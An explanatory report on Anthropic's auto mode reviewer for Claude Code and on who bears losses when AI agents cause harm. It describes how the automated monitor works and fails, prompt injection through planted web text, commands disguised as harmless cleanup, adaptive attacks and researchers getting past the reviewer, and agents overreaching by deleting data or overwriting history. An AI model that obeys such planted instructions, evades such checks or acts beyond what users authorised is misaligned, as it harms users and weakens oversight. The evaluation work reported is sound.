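Progent did better than auto mode in every column, which suggests that a protection can be fairly strict without interfering with the agent's work. But when a weaker model wrote Progent's lists, the share of tasks completed fell by 5.2 percentage points. The comparison with auto mode is also rough, because Sharma and colleagues had to test auto mode inside Claude Code and could score only the actions that the agent agreed to propose.

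### Claude's auto mode

Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code in March 2026 as a preview for Team plan customers. The mode sends the agent's riskier actions to an automated reviewer instead of the user.

#### What the reviewer sees and blocks

The agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files in the project folder, because developers can usually inspect and reverse those changes. The reviewer checks shell commands, web requests, use of connected services and changes outside the folder.

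The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve something. It also hides the web pages and files the agent has read, so instructions planted there can't reach the reviewer. If a page tells the agent to send private data to a stranger, the reviewer sees only that the agent is about to send the data and that the user never asked for this. A separate program scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspicious text.

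Anthropic found that the reviewer did worse at catching overreach when it could see everything. But with so much hidden, the reviewer can't always check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job 123, the reviewer may be unable to determine whether the agent looked that number up or invented it.

The reviewer has more than 20 rules for what to block, covering destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, skipping checks, and interfering with other people's work. It then considers exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic told it to read authorisation narrowly, so a request to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project) doesn't permit the agent to delete copies on a shared server. Auto mode also ignores very broad standing permissions, such as the rules many users had written to let the agent run any Python program.

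By August, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the reviewer is never supposed to approve, including sending secrets outside. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. The agent may also ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If it is running where nobody can answer, it stops. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, include at least one block.

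#### How often it is wrong

The reviewer works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and is supposed to block when in doubt. The second reasons more carefully about whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic published these error rates at launch:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
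| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system far less annoying but lets more harmful actions through. If an agent took 1,000 actions, five of them harmful, then at these rates the reviewer would stop about four of the five and wrongly block four harmless ones. The volunteers who saw the best prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues would also have stopped about four harmful actions, but would have refused 141 harmless ones.

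The 17% comes from only 52 real cases at Anthropic, so the true rate for such cases could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change, the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Robb's permission to send replies went wrong in much the same way.

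Claude Code's auto mode does much worse when instructions are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 system maintenance requests with clear goals but unclear limits. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because it never checks edits inside the project folder, which made up 37% of all the actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70% of the harmful ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

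Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. But people often give vague instructions. Someone who tells an agent to "sort out my inbox" has said even less about the limits than Ji's test users did.

A harmful command can also look harmless. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard cleanup command that deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, where a project file redefines the command. In 102 tasks with hidden damage of this kind, 63% ended in harm with auto mode and 72% with no approval. On a broader set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. These tests used other companies' models for both the agent and the reviewer, so Anthropic's own combination might do better.

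Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs each command in a sealed environment, shows a reviewer what changed, and undoes the changes if the reviewer objects. With Caper, 7.8% of the tasks with hidden damage ended in harm, and it blocked 1% of otherwise identical safe tasks. Without seeing the changes, the same reviewer blocked 62% of the safe tasks. Showing a reviewer what an action does works better than making the reviewer stricter.

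Caper would be harder to use for consumer agents because some of their actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone the way deleting a file can. The reviewer could still check the finished message and its recipient before the agent sends it, or the final total before the agent makes a purchase.

Anthropic has also improved the reviewer. It hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the projects it was protecting, the reviewer missed 7% of these attacks, down from 12%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

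#### Prompt injection

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test three Claude models running in auto mode against prompt injection in July 2026. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on each model, and none of the attempts succeeded.

The reviewer probably made little difference, because the same kind of attack succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, against recent Claude models with no permission checks. Automated review helped more with OpenAI's Codex. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access, and 5.83% of the time with its automated reviewer on.

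OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs also gave both agents the same basic browser tool, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. So the figures compare coding agents and their models, and don't measure how well either company's browser agent protects its users. Leaving out those safeguards could matter, because OpenAI's model was more vulnerable in tasks that used a browser than in those that returned plain text.

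Zero successes also don't prove that no attack works. A result of zero in 72 scenarios is consistent with attacks being able to succeed in about 4% of similar scenarios, and repeating a scenario ten times adds little evidence about different ones. The test attacks were designed for an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works. An outside researcher got past auto mode in most of a small number of attempts before the end of August, according to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) and *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley).

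#### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. An AI model rated how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting records from a business's live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions with auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

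This evidence for auto mode is weaker than it looks because users chose their own mode instead of being randomly assigned one. Those who chose auto mode may have been more experienced or working on safer projects.

The flagging can also distort the comparison between auto mode and manual approval. Suppose each handled 100,000 sessions, and each led to 63 cases of serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual sessions, including all 63, the rate of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 of the auto mode sessions, again including all 63, perhaps because a blocked command looks suspicious in the records, the rate would be 2.4%. Auto mode would appear to have cut serious harm by more than half, even though the number of cases was the same.

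The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because people may turn on auto mode for longer and riskier tasks. Anthropic could have settled the question by switching the default for a random half of new users and comparing all of their sessions.

#### From coding to everyday tasks

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Users who had already chosen another default might be asked once whether to switch. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would start extending auto mode to most Claude apps the following week.

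The published error rates are all for Claude Code, a coding agent. A reviewer that catches a database deletion may be worse at catching a bad deal on a sofa or a message that would upset the user's sister. Ajar's banking and travel tasks are closer to what consumers do. In those tasks, auto mode left the agent able to do many things it didn't need to do, though it rarely interfered with the tasks.

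Claude Duet, which Anthropic opened to a waitlist of US subscribers on 21 October, depends on the same reviewer. Anthropic added a second check that examines each message for sensitive information. Such a check might have detected the address in Robb's reply, but it couldn't have determined whether he wanted this buyer to have it.

### Rare failures and millions of users

A low miss rate can still mean many victims. Suppose ten million people use an agent and each agent attempts one seriously harmful action a year. If a reviewer catches 89% of these, as auto mode did with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, 1.1 million harmful actions still go ahead. The number would be 8.6 million if people approved each action instead and caught 13.6% of the harmful ones.

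Attackers can also try repeatedly. Anthropic reports that in one set of prompt injection tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. An attacker with no particular target could instead send one message to a million inboxes that agents read, and at a 0.1% success rate it would work on about 1,000 of them.

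Another drawback of sharing one reviewer is that an attack that gets past it may work on all the company's customers at once, whereas users who check their own agents make different mistakes. But the company can also fix the problem for all its customers at once, which it can't do with users' attention.

Several protections together should catch more attacks than one alone, but how many more depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Suppose an agent obeys 1% of hidden instructions and its reviewer misses 10% of the resulting actions. If the two failures are unrelated, one attack in 1,000 succeeds. If whatever fools the agent always fools the reviewer too, one in 100 succeeds. Wang and colleagues object to using one language model to guard another because both may fail in the same cases. To address this, Anthropic keeps hostile text away from the reviewer, so an attacker can influence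 it only indirectly, through the agent's actions.

Limits on access matter most when the other protections have failed. A reviewer makes a fraudulent payment less likely, but if one goes through anyway, a $100 cap limits how much the user loses.

### Decisions nobody sees

Wang and colleagues also argue that people can't judge how much to trust a safeguard they never see, or work out why it blocked something they wanted. Suppose a user tells an agent to cancel a gym membership, and the reviewer blocks the cancellation email because cancelling is hard to reverse. The agent saves a draft instead, as a safer option. Unless it explains this clearly, the user may keep paying for the gym.

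Showing users every decision would bring back the constant prompts. A company could instead list blocked actions in a short summary at the end of each task, so users could correct mistaken blocks afterward. Mistaken approvals are harder to find, because a reviewer that misses a danger won't report it. A complete record like Muse's includes these approvals, but someone has to read the record to find them.

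### Who does the testing

Most of the favourable results for auto mode come from Anthropic or companies it paid. Anthropic has also published some unflattering figures, including the 17%. But it decides which tests to run and which results to publish, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

The outside tests produced worse results, partly because their designers chose harder cases. These researchers have their own interests. Wu and colleagues compared auto mode with a system they had built. *Ajar*'s first author had helped create AC4A, although AC4A lost more tasks than any other protection in that test.

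Meta could greatly improve the evidence by publishing any error rates for Sentinel. All of these companies could let outsiders choose the attacks, and could report how many harmful actions per million get past their protections in ordinary use and how many legitimate ones the protections block.

Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Until then, he prefers to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That would rule out much of what consumer agents are for, such as answering email. But a company could divide the work between one agent that reads strangers' websites to compare hotels, without access to the user's inbox, and another that handles the inbox without access to the web.

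## Who should pay when an agent does harm?

Even a good automated reviewer lets some harmful actions through, and each one leaves somebody with a loss. Rules about who pays also affect how often harm happens, because whoever pays has a reason to prevent further harm.

### The least-cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting a loss on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, often called the least-cost avoider. Applied to agents, the argument goes like this:

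1. A loss should fall on the least-cost avoider, who will then pay for prevention whenever it costs less than the harm.
2. A company that sells an agent sees attacks on all its users and can change the product for everyone at once.
3. Users see only their own agent, spend a lot of time checking it, and still miss many harmful actions.
4. So the company should bear most losses that come from a failure of detection.

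Suppose an agent has ten million users, and better filtering would cost its maker $20 million a year, or $2 per user. If each user instead spent a minute a day checking the agent's record, that time would be worth about $122 a year at $20 an hour. Even if checking prevented as much harm as filtering, it would cost about 60 times as much. But if users bear the losses, the company has little reason besides its reputation to spend the $2.

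Users willing to pay extra for a safer agent can't tell which one is safer, because companies such as Meta don't publish their agents' error rates.

The argument doesn't always imply that the agent's maker should pay. A marketplace may be better placed to remove a fake listing, and a bank to stop an unusual payment. The thief could most easily prevent the harm, but can rarely be made to pay for it.

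### Careless users and cautious companies

One objection to full refunds is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay. Suppose checking a seller's reviews takes a minute of the user's time, worth 33 cents, and lowers the chance of a $500 loss by one percentage point. The check saves $5 on average, but a user who expects a full refund may not bother.

Let s be the part of the loss that the user still bears, Δp the amount by which the check lowers the chance of a loss, and c the cost of the check. A user who thinks only about their own costs will make the check if:

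Δp × s > c

If users pay the first $50 of any loss, the check is worth 50 cents to them, which is enough to justify the minute it takes. Even fully refunded victims lose time. If they spend ten hours sorting things out, as in Herley's phishing example, that time is worth $200, which makes the check worth $2. Moral hazard also applies to companies, and a careless company puts all its users at risk.

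Companies would also pass the cost of refunds on to users. In the previous section's example, an agent with ten million users carried out 1.1 million harmful actions a year despite its reviewer. If each action did $50 of damage, refunds would add $5.50 a year to the cost of serving each user. At $2,000 each, they would add $220, nearly doubling the price of a $20 monthly subscription. Users bear the cost of the damage with or without refunds, but they can see a higher price before they buy. But careful users would then pay for careless ones, and nobody could choose a cheaper agent and accept the risk.

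Some companies may withhold features. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the biggest US banks let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own. This limit protects people whose agents might be hijacked, but it makes agents less useful to people who wanted help paying bills.

Platforms can have motives besides safety for keeping agents out. In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent made by Perplexity, which had logged in to customers' accounts with the customers' permission. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) cites the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which pointed out that letting a platform block agents its customers have authorized could restrict consumers' choices while protecting the platform's advertising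 revenue.

The least-cost argument is weakest for harms that only the user could foresee. Contract law has an old rule for such harms. In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), an English court decided that a carrier that delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late didn't owe the mill's lost profits, because the carrier hadn't known that the mill would stand idle. An agent's maker similarly can't tell which users are hiding from a violent former partner and so have far more to fear from a leaked address than Matt Robb did. But it can be sure that some are, and it can have the agent ask everyone before giving out an address. The maker has a poor case for leaving the loss with the user if the agent never asked, and a much better one if the agent asked clearly and the user said yes.

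### Disputed withdrawals in the US and Britain

Banking offers some evidence on how serious moral hazard is. Ross Anderson, in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), compared how American and British banks treated customers who denied making a withdrawal from a cash machine. After a US court believed a customer over her bank's experts, the Federal Reserve required banks to refund disputed transactions unless they could prove the customer was committing fraud. British banks insisted that their systems were never at fault and that the customers must be lying, mistaken, or victims of theft by friends or relatives.

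The American rule led to false claims, but Anderson cited an estimate that these cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year. He also thought the rule had encouraged banks to invest in security technology such as encryption and video.

British banks had less reason to look for their own faults. They argued that a computer problem would produce disputed withdrawals all over the country, so those near a customer's home must be due to the customer's negligence. But thefts by bank staff also tended to happen at machines near the victim's home. A government minister said in 1992 that errors affected at most two transactions in three million. Under pressure from a lawsuit, the estimate rose in stages to one in 34,000, and Anderson guessed one in 10,000. He also thought the banks' denials encouraged staff to steal, since they were unlikely to get caught.

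Anderson was advising customers who were suing the banks. He gives no totals for fraud in the two countries, so his comparison can't show that the American rule reduced losses. The $15,000 figure also covers only dishonesty, not carelessness. Still, the comparison suggests that banks could afford a generous refund rule.

If customers have to bear losses when they are careless, somebody has to define careful behaviour. *International Comparison of Bank Fraud Reimbursement* (Becker, Hutchings and colleagues, 2016) compared the terms of 30 banks in 25 countries. Some banks banned customers from writing down a PIN, while others allowed it if the customer disguised the number. A Kuwaiti bank advised customers not to ask for receipts, but other banks told them to keep theirs. Only 35% of the 151 people in Germany, the US and Britain who were tested on such terms fully understood them.

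The same researchers describe earlier contracts that made customers liable for any online transaction the bank said was made with their password. In most countries, by contrast, a forged signature on a cheque had never bound anyone. Companies could come to use an agent's log as banks used the password. The company would produce a record showing that the user pressed "Allow Always", and the user would have to explain why that didn't cover what the agent did.

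### Britain's refunds for scams

Since October 2024, Britain has made banks and other payment firms refund eligible customers who were tricked into authorising a domestic bank transfer. In these authorised push payment scams, a criminal might, for example, pose as a builder who is owed a deposit. The sending and receiving firms each pay half of the refund.

The rule leaves customers with some reason to be careful. Firms can deduct up to £100 from a claim, don't have to refund more than £85,000, and can refuse someone who took too little care, unless that person was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) says the deduction and the maximum recognise the role of customer caution. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* says the regulator lowered the maximum from a planned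 £415,000 after parts of the banking industry raised concerns.

In the first 18 months, firms refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They rejected 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the regulator, compared the rule's first year with 2023. The value of scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Larger improvements at the worst firms are what one would expect if liability made firms try harder, although unusually bad figures also tend to improve on their own.

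UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, disagrees that the problem is shrinking. Its figures show a 19% rise in these scams in 2025, but they include scams from before the rule because it counts a scam when a firm closes the claim. Frontier counts scams by when they happened, but its 21% figure covers only those reported within six months, so it misses many investment and romance scams. Both sets of figures can be right, and it is too early to know whether the rule reduced these slower scams.

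#### Did customers become careless?

Frontier found no evidence that customers had become less careful, but its evidence is limited. Rejected claims measure carelessness only indirectly, and firms told Frontier that it was hard to reject a claim even when they thought the customer had been careless. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, so the rest could not have become careless because of it. FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week* reports on a survey by the regulator in which refunded victims said they felt more vigilant, but people's descriptions of their own vigilance have been unreliable in experiments with agents.

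Losses fell even though most customers didn't know that anything had changed, so the improvement probably came from the firms. They reported adding fraud monitoring, payment holds, specialist teams and better warnings, and many said the rule had motivated or sped up this work.

#### What the rule cost

Frontier estimates that firms spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration, or about £1 per British adult. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in scams leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. But scams involving international payments, which the rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million. If the rule caused that whole rise, and slower scams fell as much as the others, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. These figures leave out the victims' distress and any growth in scams that the rule prevented.

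Some customers probably faced more delays when making payments, though Frontier found little evidence that the delays caused serious harm. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* also reports no evidence that firms have left the market, which some people had predicted. But the evaluation covers only one year, and a firm deciding whether to offer a new agent can stay out of the market more easily than a bank that already handles people's salaries can leave it.

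UK Finance also complains that only banks pay, although most scams begin online or by phone. If banks had to refund every purchase by a hijacked agent, they would have a similar complaint, because they can't fix the agent. One option, based on the British rule, is to let a customer claim from one company and then have the companies involved divide the bill.

### What US payment law covers

US law protects people well against charges they didn't authorise. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for retail banks, sets out the rules. For debit cards and bank transfers, the $50 limit that Herley relied on rises to $500 if the customer takes more than two days to report the problem, and after 60 days there is no limit. Credit card customers can lose at most $50. The bank or card issuer has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised.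 The major card networks also voluntarily reduce the customer's liability to zero.

These protections become uncertain once the customer has given an agent access. For debit cards and bank transfers, customers can be liable if they gave their card or login to another person who then went beyond what they had agreed. The protection for credit cards doesn't apply if the buyer had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card. Both rules make sense when, for example, a nephew borrows a card to buy petrol and uses it to buy a television. It is unclear whether they also apply to software.

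If a court treats the agent like the nephew, the customer may have to pay for its mistakes. If the court treats the agent as the customer's own tool, the bank can argue that the customer made the purchase. The debit rule makes an exception for someone who obtained the card through fraud, but in a prompt injection attack, the thief never obtains the card and instead influences the agent that has it. So when Painter told Kiplinger that banks hold customers responsible for their agents' purchases, he described a likely outcome, not a settled rule.

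The white paper also warns that agents may choose newer forms of payment, such as digital currencies, because they are cheaper. These may lack the protections of cards, and a person who told an agent to find the lowest price might never notice the difference.

### Banks and the Federal Trade Commission

In September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America, Capital One and ING, published principles for purchases by agents. They want each purchase to have a record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that the banks warned that users may have to pay if an authorised agent misunderstands them.

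GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) also stresses records. GLEIF, a foundation that manages identification codes for organisations, argues that existing law can already assign liability but that proof of what the user delegated is missing. Such proof would settle a dispute in which the user set a limit of $400 and the agent spent $900. It would have helped Robb much less, because everyone agrees on which button he pressed and the dispute is about what it meant. The banks' principles also don't bind other companies, and Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, reports that financial technology and payment companies were already pressing ahead.

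The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has been firmer with the companies that make agents. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, said on 25 September that existing laws should be tried before Congress writes new ones, and that talking about agents as if they were people is an attempt to shield companies from liability. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes him as saying that "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Ferguson was talking about companies, but the person who tells a consumer agent what to do is often the user.

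The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It concerns safety controls on agents and the handling of consumer data, among other things. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. A company might argue that the user could have avoided the injury by reading a permission prompt. Experiments in which people approved most of the dangerous actions would then be useful evidence for the FTC. But consumers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, so someone who lost $300 would have to rely on the agency to act.

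Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant can't argue that the AI caused the harm on its own, according to Competition Policy International. The law covers people who use an AI system as well as companies that build or change one, so a Californian seller whose agent misled a buyer couldn't simply blame the agent.

### Terms of service

Companies use their terms of service to limit what they owe users. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Meta's general terms had a similar cap, and Anthropic's was the greater of $100 and six months' payments. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, and a free user could recover at most $100 from either. OpenAI sent most disputes to private arbitration unless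 the user opted out, while Anthropic sent them to courts in San Francisco.

Companies can promise more for particular products, as Meta did when it announced purchase protection for Muse. But users can't negotiate the standard terms and rarely read them. According to the Consumer Bankers Association's white paper, most online services also use arbitration clauses that restrict class actions, in which many people with small losses sue together. Without a class action, few people would pursue a $300 claim against a large company.

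These terms don't bind people who never accepted them, such as the buyer who waited outside Robb's building. Courts can also refuse to enforce terms that conflict with consumer law, and some losses fall under product liability law, which a company often can't escape by contract.

### Warnings and safer designs

The American Law Institute's Restatement on product liability, an influential summary of US law, says that if a company can reasonably design a danger out of a product, a warning that leaves much of the danger in place isn't enough. One reason is that users may be inattentive. For example, a company that leaves a cheap guard off a saw can't make up for it with a label telling users to keep their fingers away from the blade.

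On this principle, telling users to monitor their agent would not excuse a company that could easily have stopped the agent from sending password reset codes to strangers. Deciding which designs are reasonable is harder. A court might well consider CaMeL too restrictive, because it kept the agent from finishing many tasks in Sharma's tests. A victim's lawyer could point instead to Progent, which would have blocked nearly as many planted attacks without reducing the number of tasks the agent finished, at least when a strong model wrote its rules.

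#### The Tesla verdict

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami had to decide what a maker owes when a user wasn't paying attention. The case concerned a 2019 crash in Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

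Tesla blamed McGee. It had told drivers to stay attentive, and he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let people use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do.

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to the driver, McGee, and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company.

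The people who won that case were bystanders. If McGee had been injured and sued Tesla, in some states he could have recovered only a third of his losses, because the jury found him 67% at fault. In many others, now including Florida, he would have recovered nothing because he was more than half to blame. An agent's user who ignored a prompt could face the same problem. But one jury's division of fault doesn't bind other courts, and a company that advertises an agent as working while the app is closed would have trouble arguing that the user should have been watching.

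#### The new European rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects even if nobody was negligent. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but the technology makes it too difficult to prove. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms, and the directive's introductory text says that a warning can't make a defective product safe.

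A court can reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault, but not merely because someone else, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. An agent's maker therefore can't reduce what it owes by blaming an attacker nobody can find.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. A European whose agent deletes the family photos may have a claim if the deletion costs them something, such as a fee for recovering the files. If the agent books the wrong flight or gives out a home address, the user would have to rely on other laws. US courts also generally don't let people use product liability law to recover purely financial losses, which are the kind that most bad purchases by agents cause.

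### A phone that doesn't work

Suppose a woman in Ohio gives an agent her credit card and asks it to buy a refurbished phone for up to $400. The table shows several ways this could go wrong.

| What happened | Who probably pays under US rules | Who could have prevented it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought a $380 phone that doesn't work on her network, which she hadn't mentioned | She does, unless the shop accepts returns or a purchase protection applies | The agent's maker, by having the agent ask about the network |
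| The agent spent $900 despite the limit | Unclear | The agent's maker, by enforcing the limit in software |
| Hidden text in a listing sent the agent to a fake shop | Unclear, though she may be able to dispute the charge because nothing arrived | The agent's maker, or the marketplace that showed the listing |
| A real shop took the money and sent nothing | The shop, if she disputes the charge | The shop |
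| The agent asked whether she wanted a phone that wouldn't work on her network, and she said yes | She does | She could, if the question was clear and she wasn't getting dozens of others |

In the first case, the shop sent what the agent ordered, and the price was within her limit, so she probably can't dispute the charge. Product liability law generally doesn't cover purely financial losses like hers. If the agent's maker uses terms like OpenAI's and she pays $20 a month, she could recover at most $240, a year's fees, and only if she showed that the company was liable. She would probably give up and keep the phone.

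If 50,000 customers have the same experience, they lose $19 million, and the company has little financial reason to make the agent ask about networks. Under a rule like Britain's, the company might have to refund everything above the first $50 unless it could show the agent had asked. Customers would have to return the phone, since otherwise some would claim they had never wanted it. The refunds would cost the company $16.5 million, less whatever it got from reselling the phones.

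The fake shop example shows why it matters which company pays. If the user disputes the charge and wins, the loss falls on her card issuer or on the bank that processed the shop's payments. Neither can make the agent better at ignoring hidden text. The agent's maker can, but it pays nothing unless the banks can recover the money from it.

Her claim is weakest in the last case, because the agent told her the one fact that mattered and she approved the purchase anyway. But the company would still need to show that her approval was a considered decision. If its own records showed that users approved 97% of such prompts, usually within a second or two, her lawyer would ask why the company had relied on a prompt.
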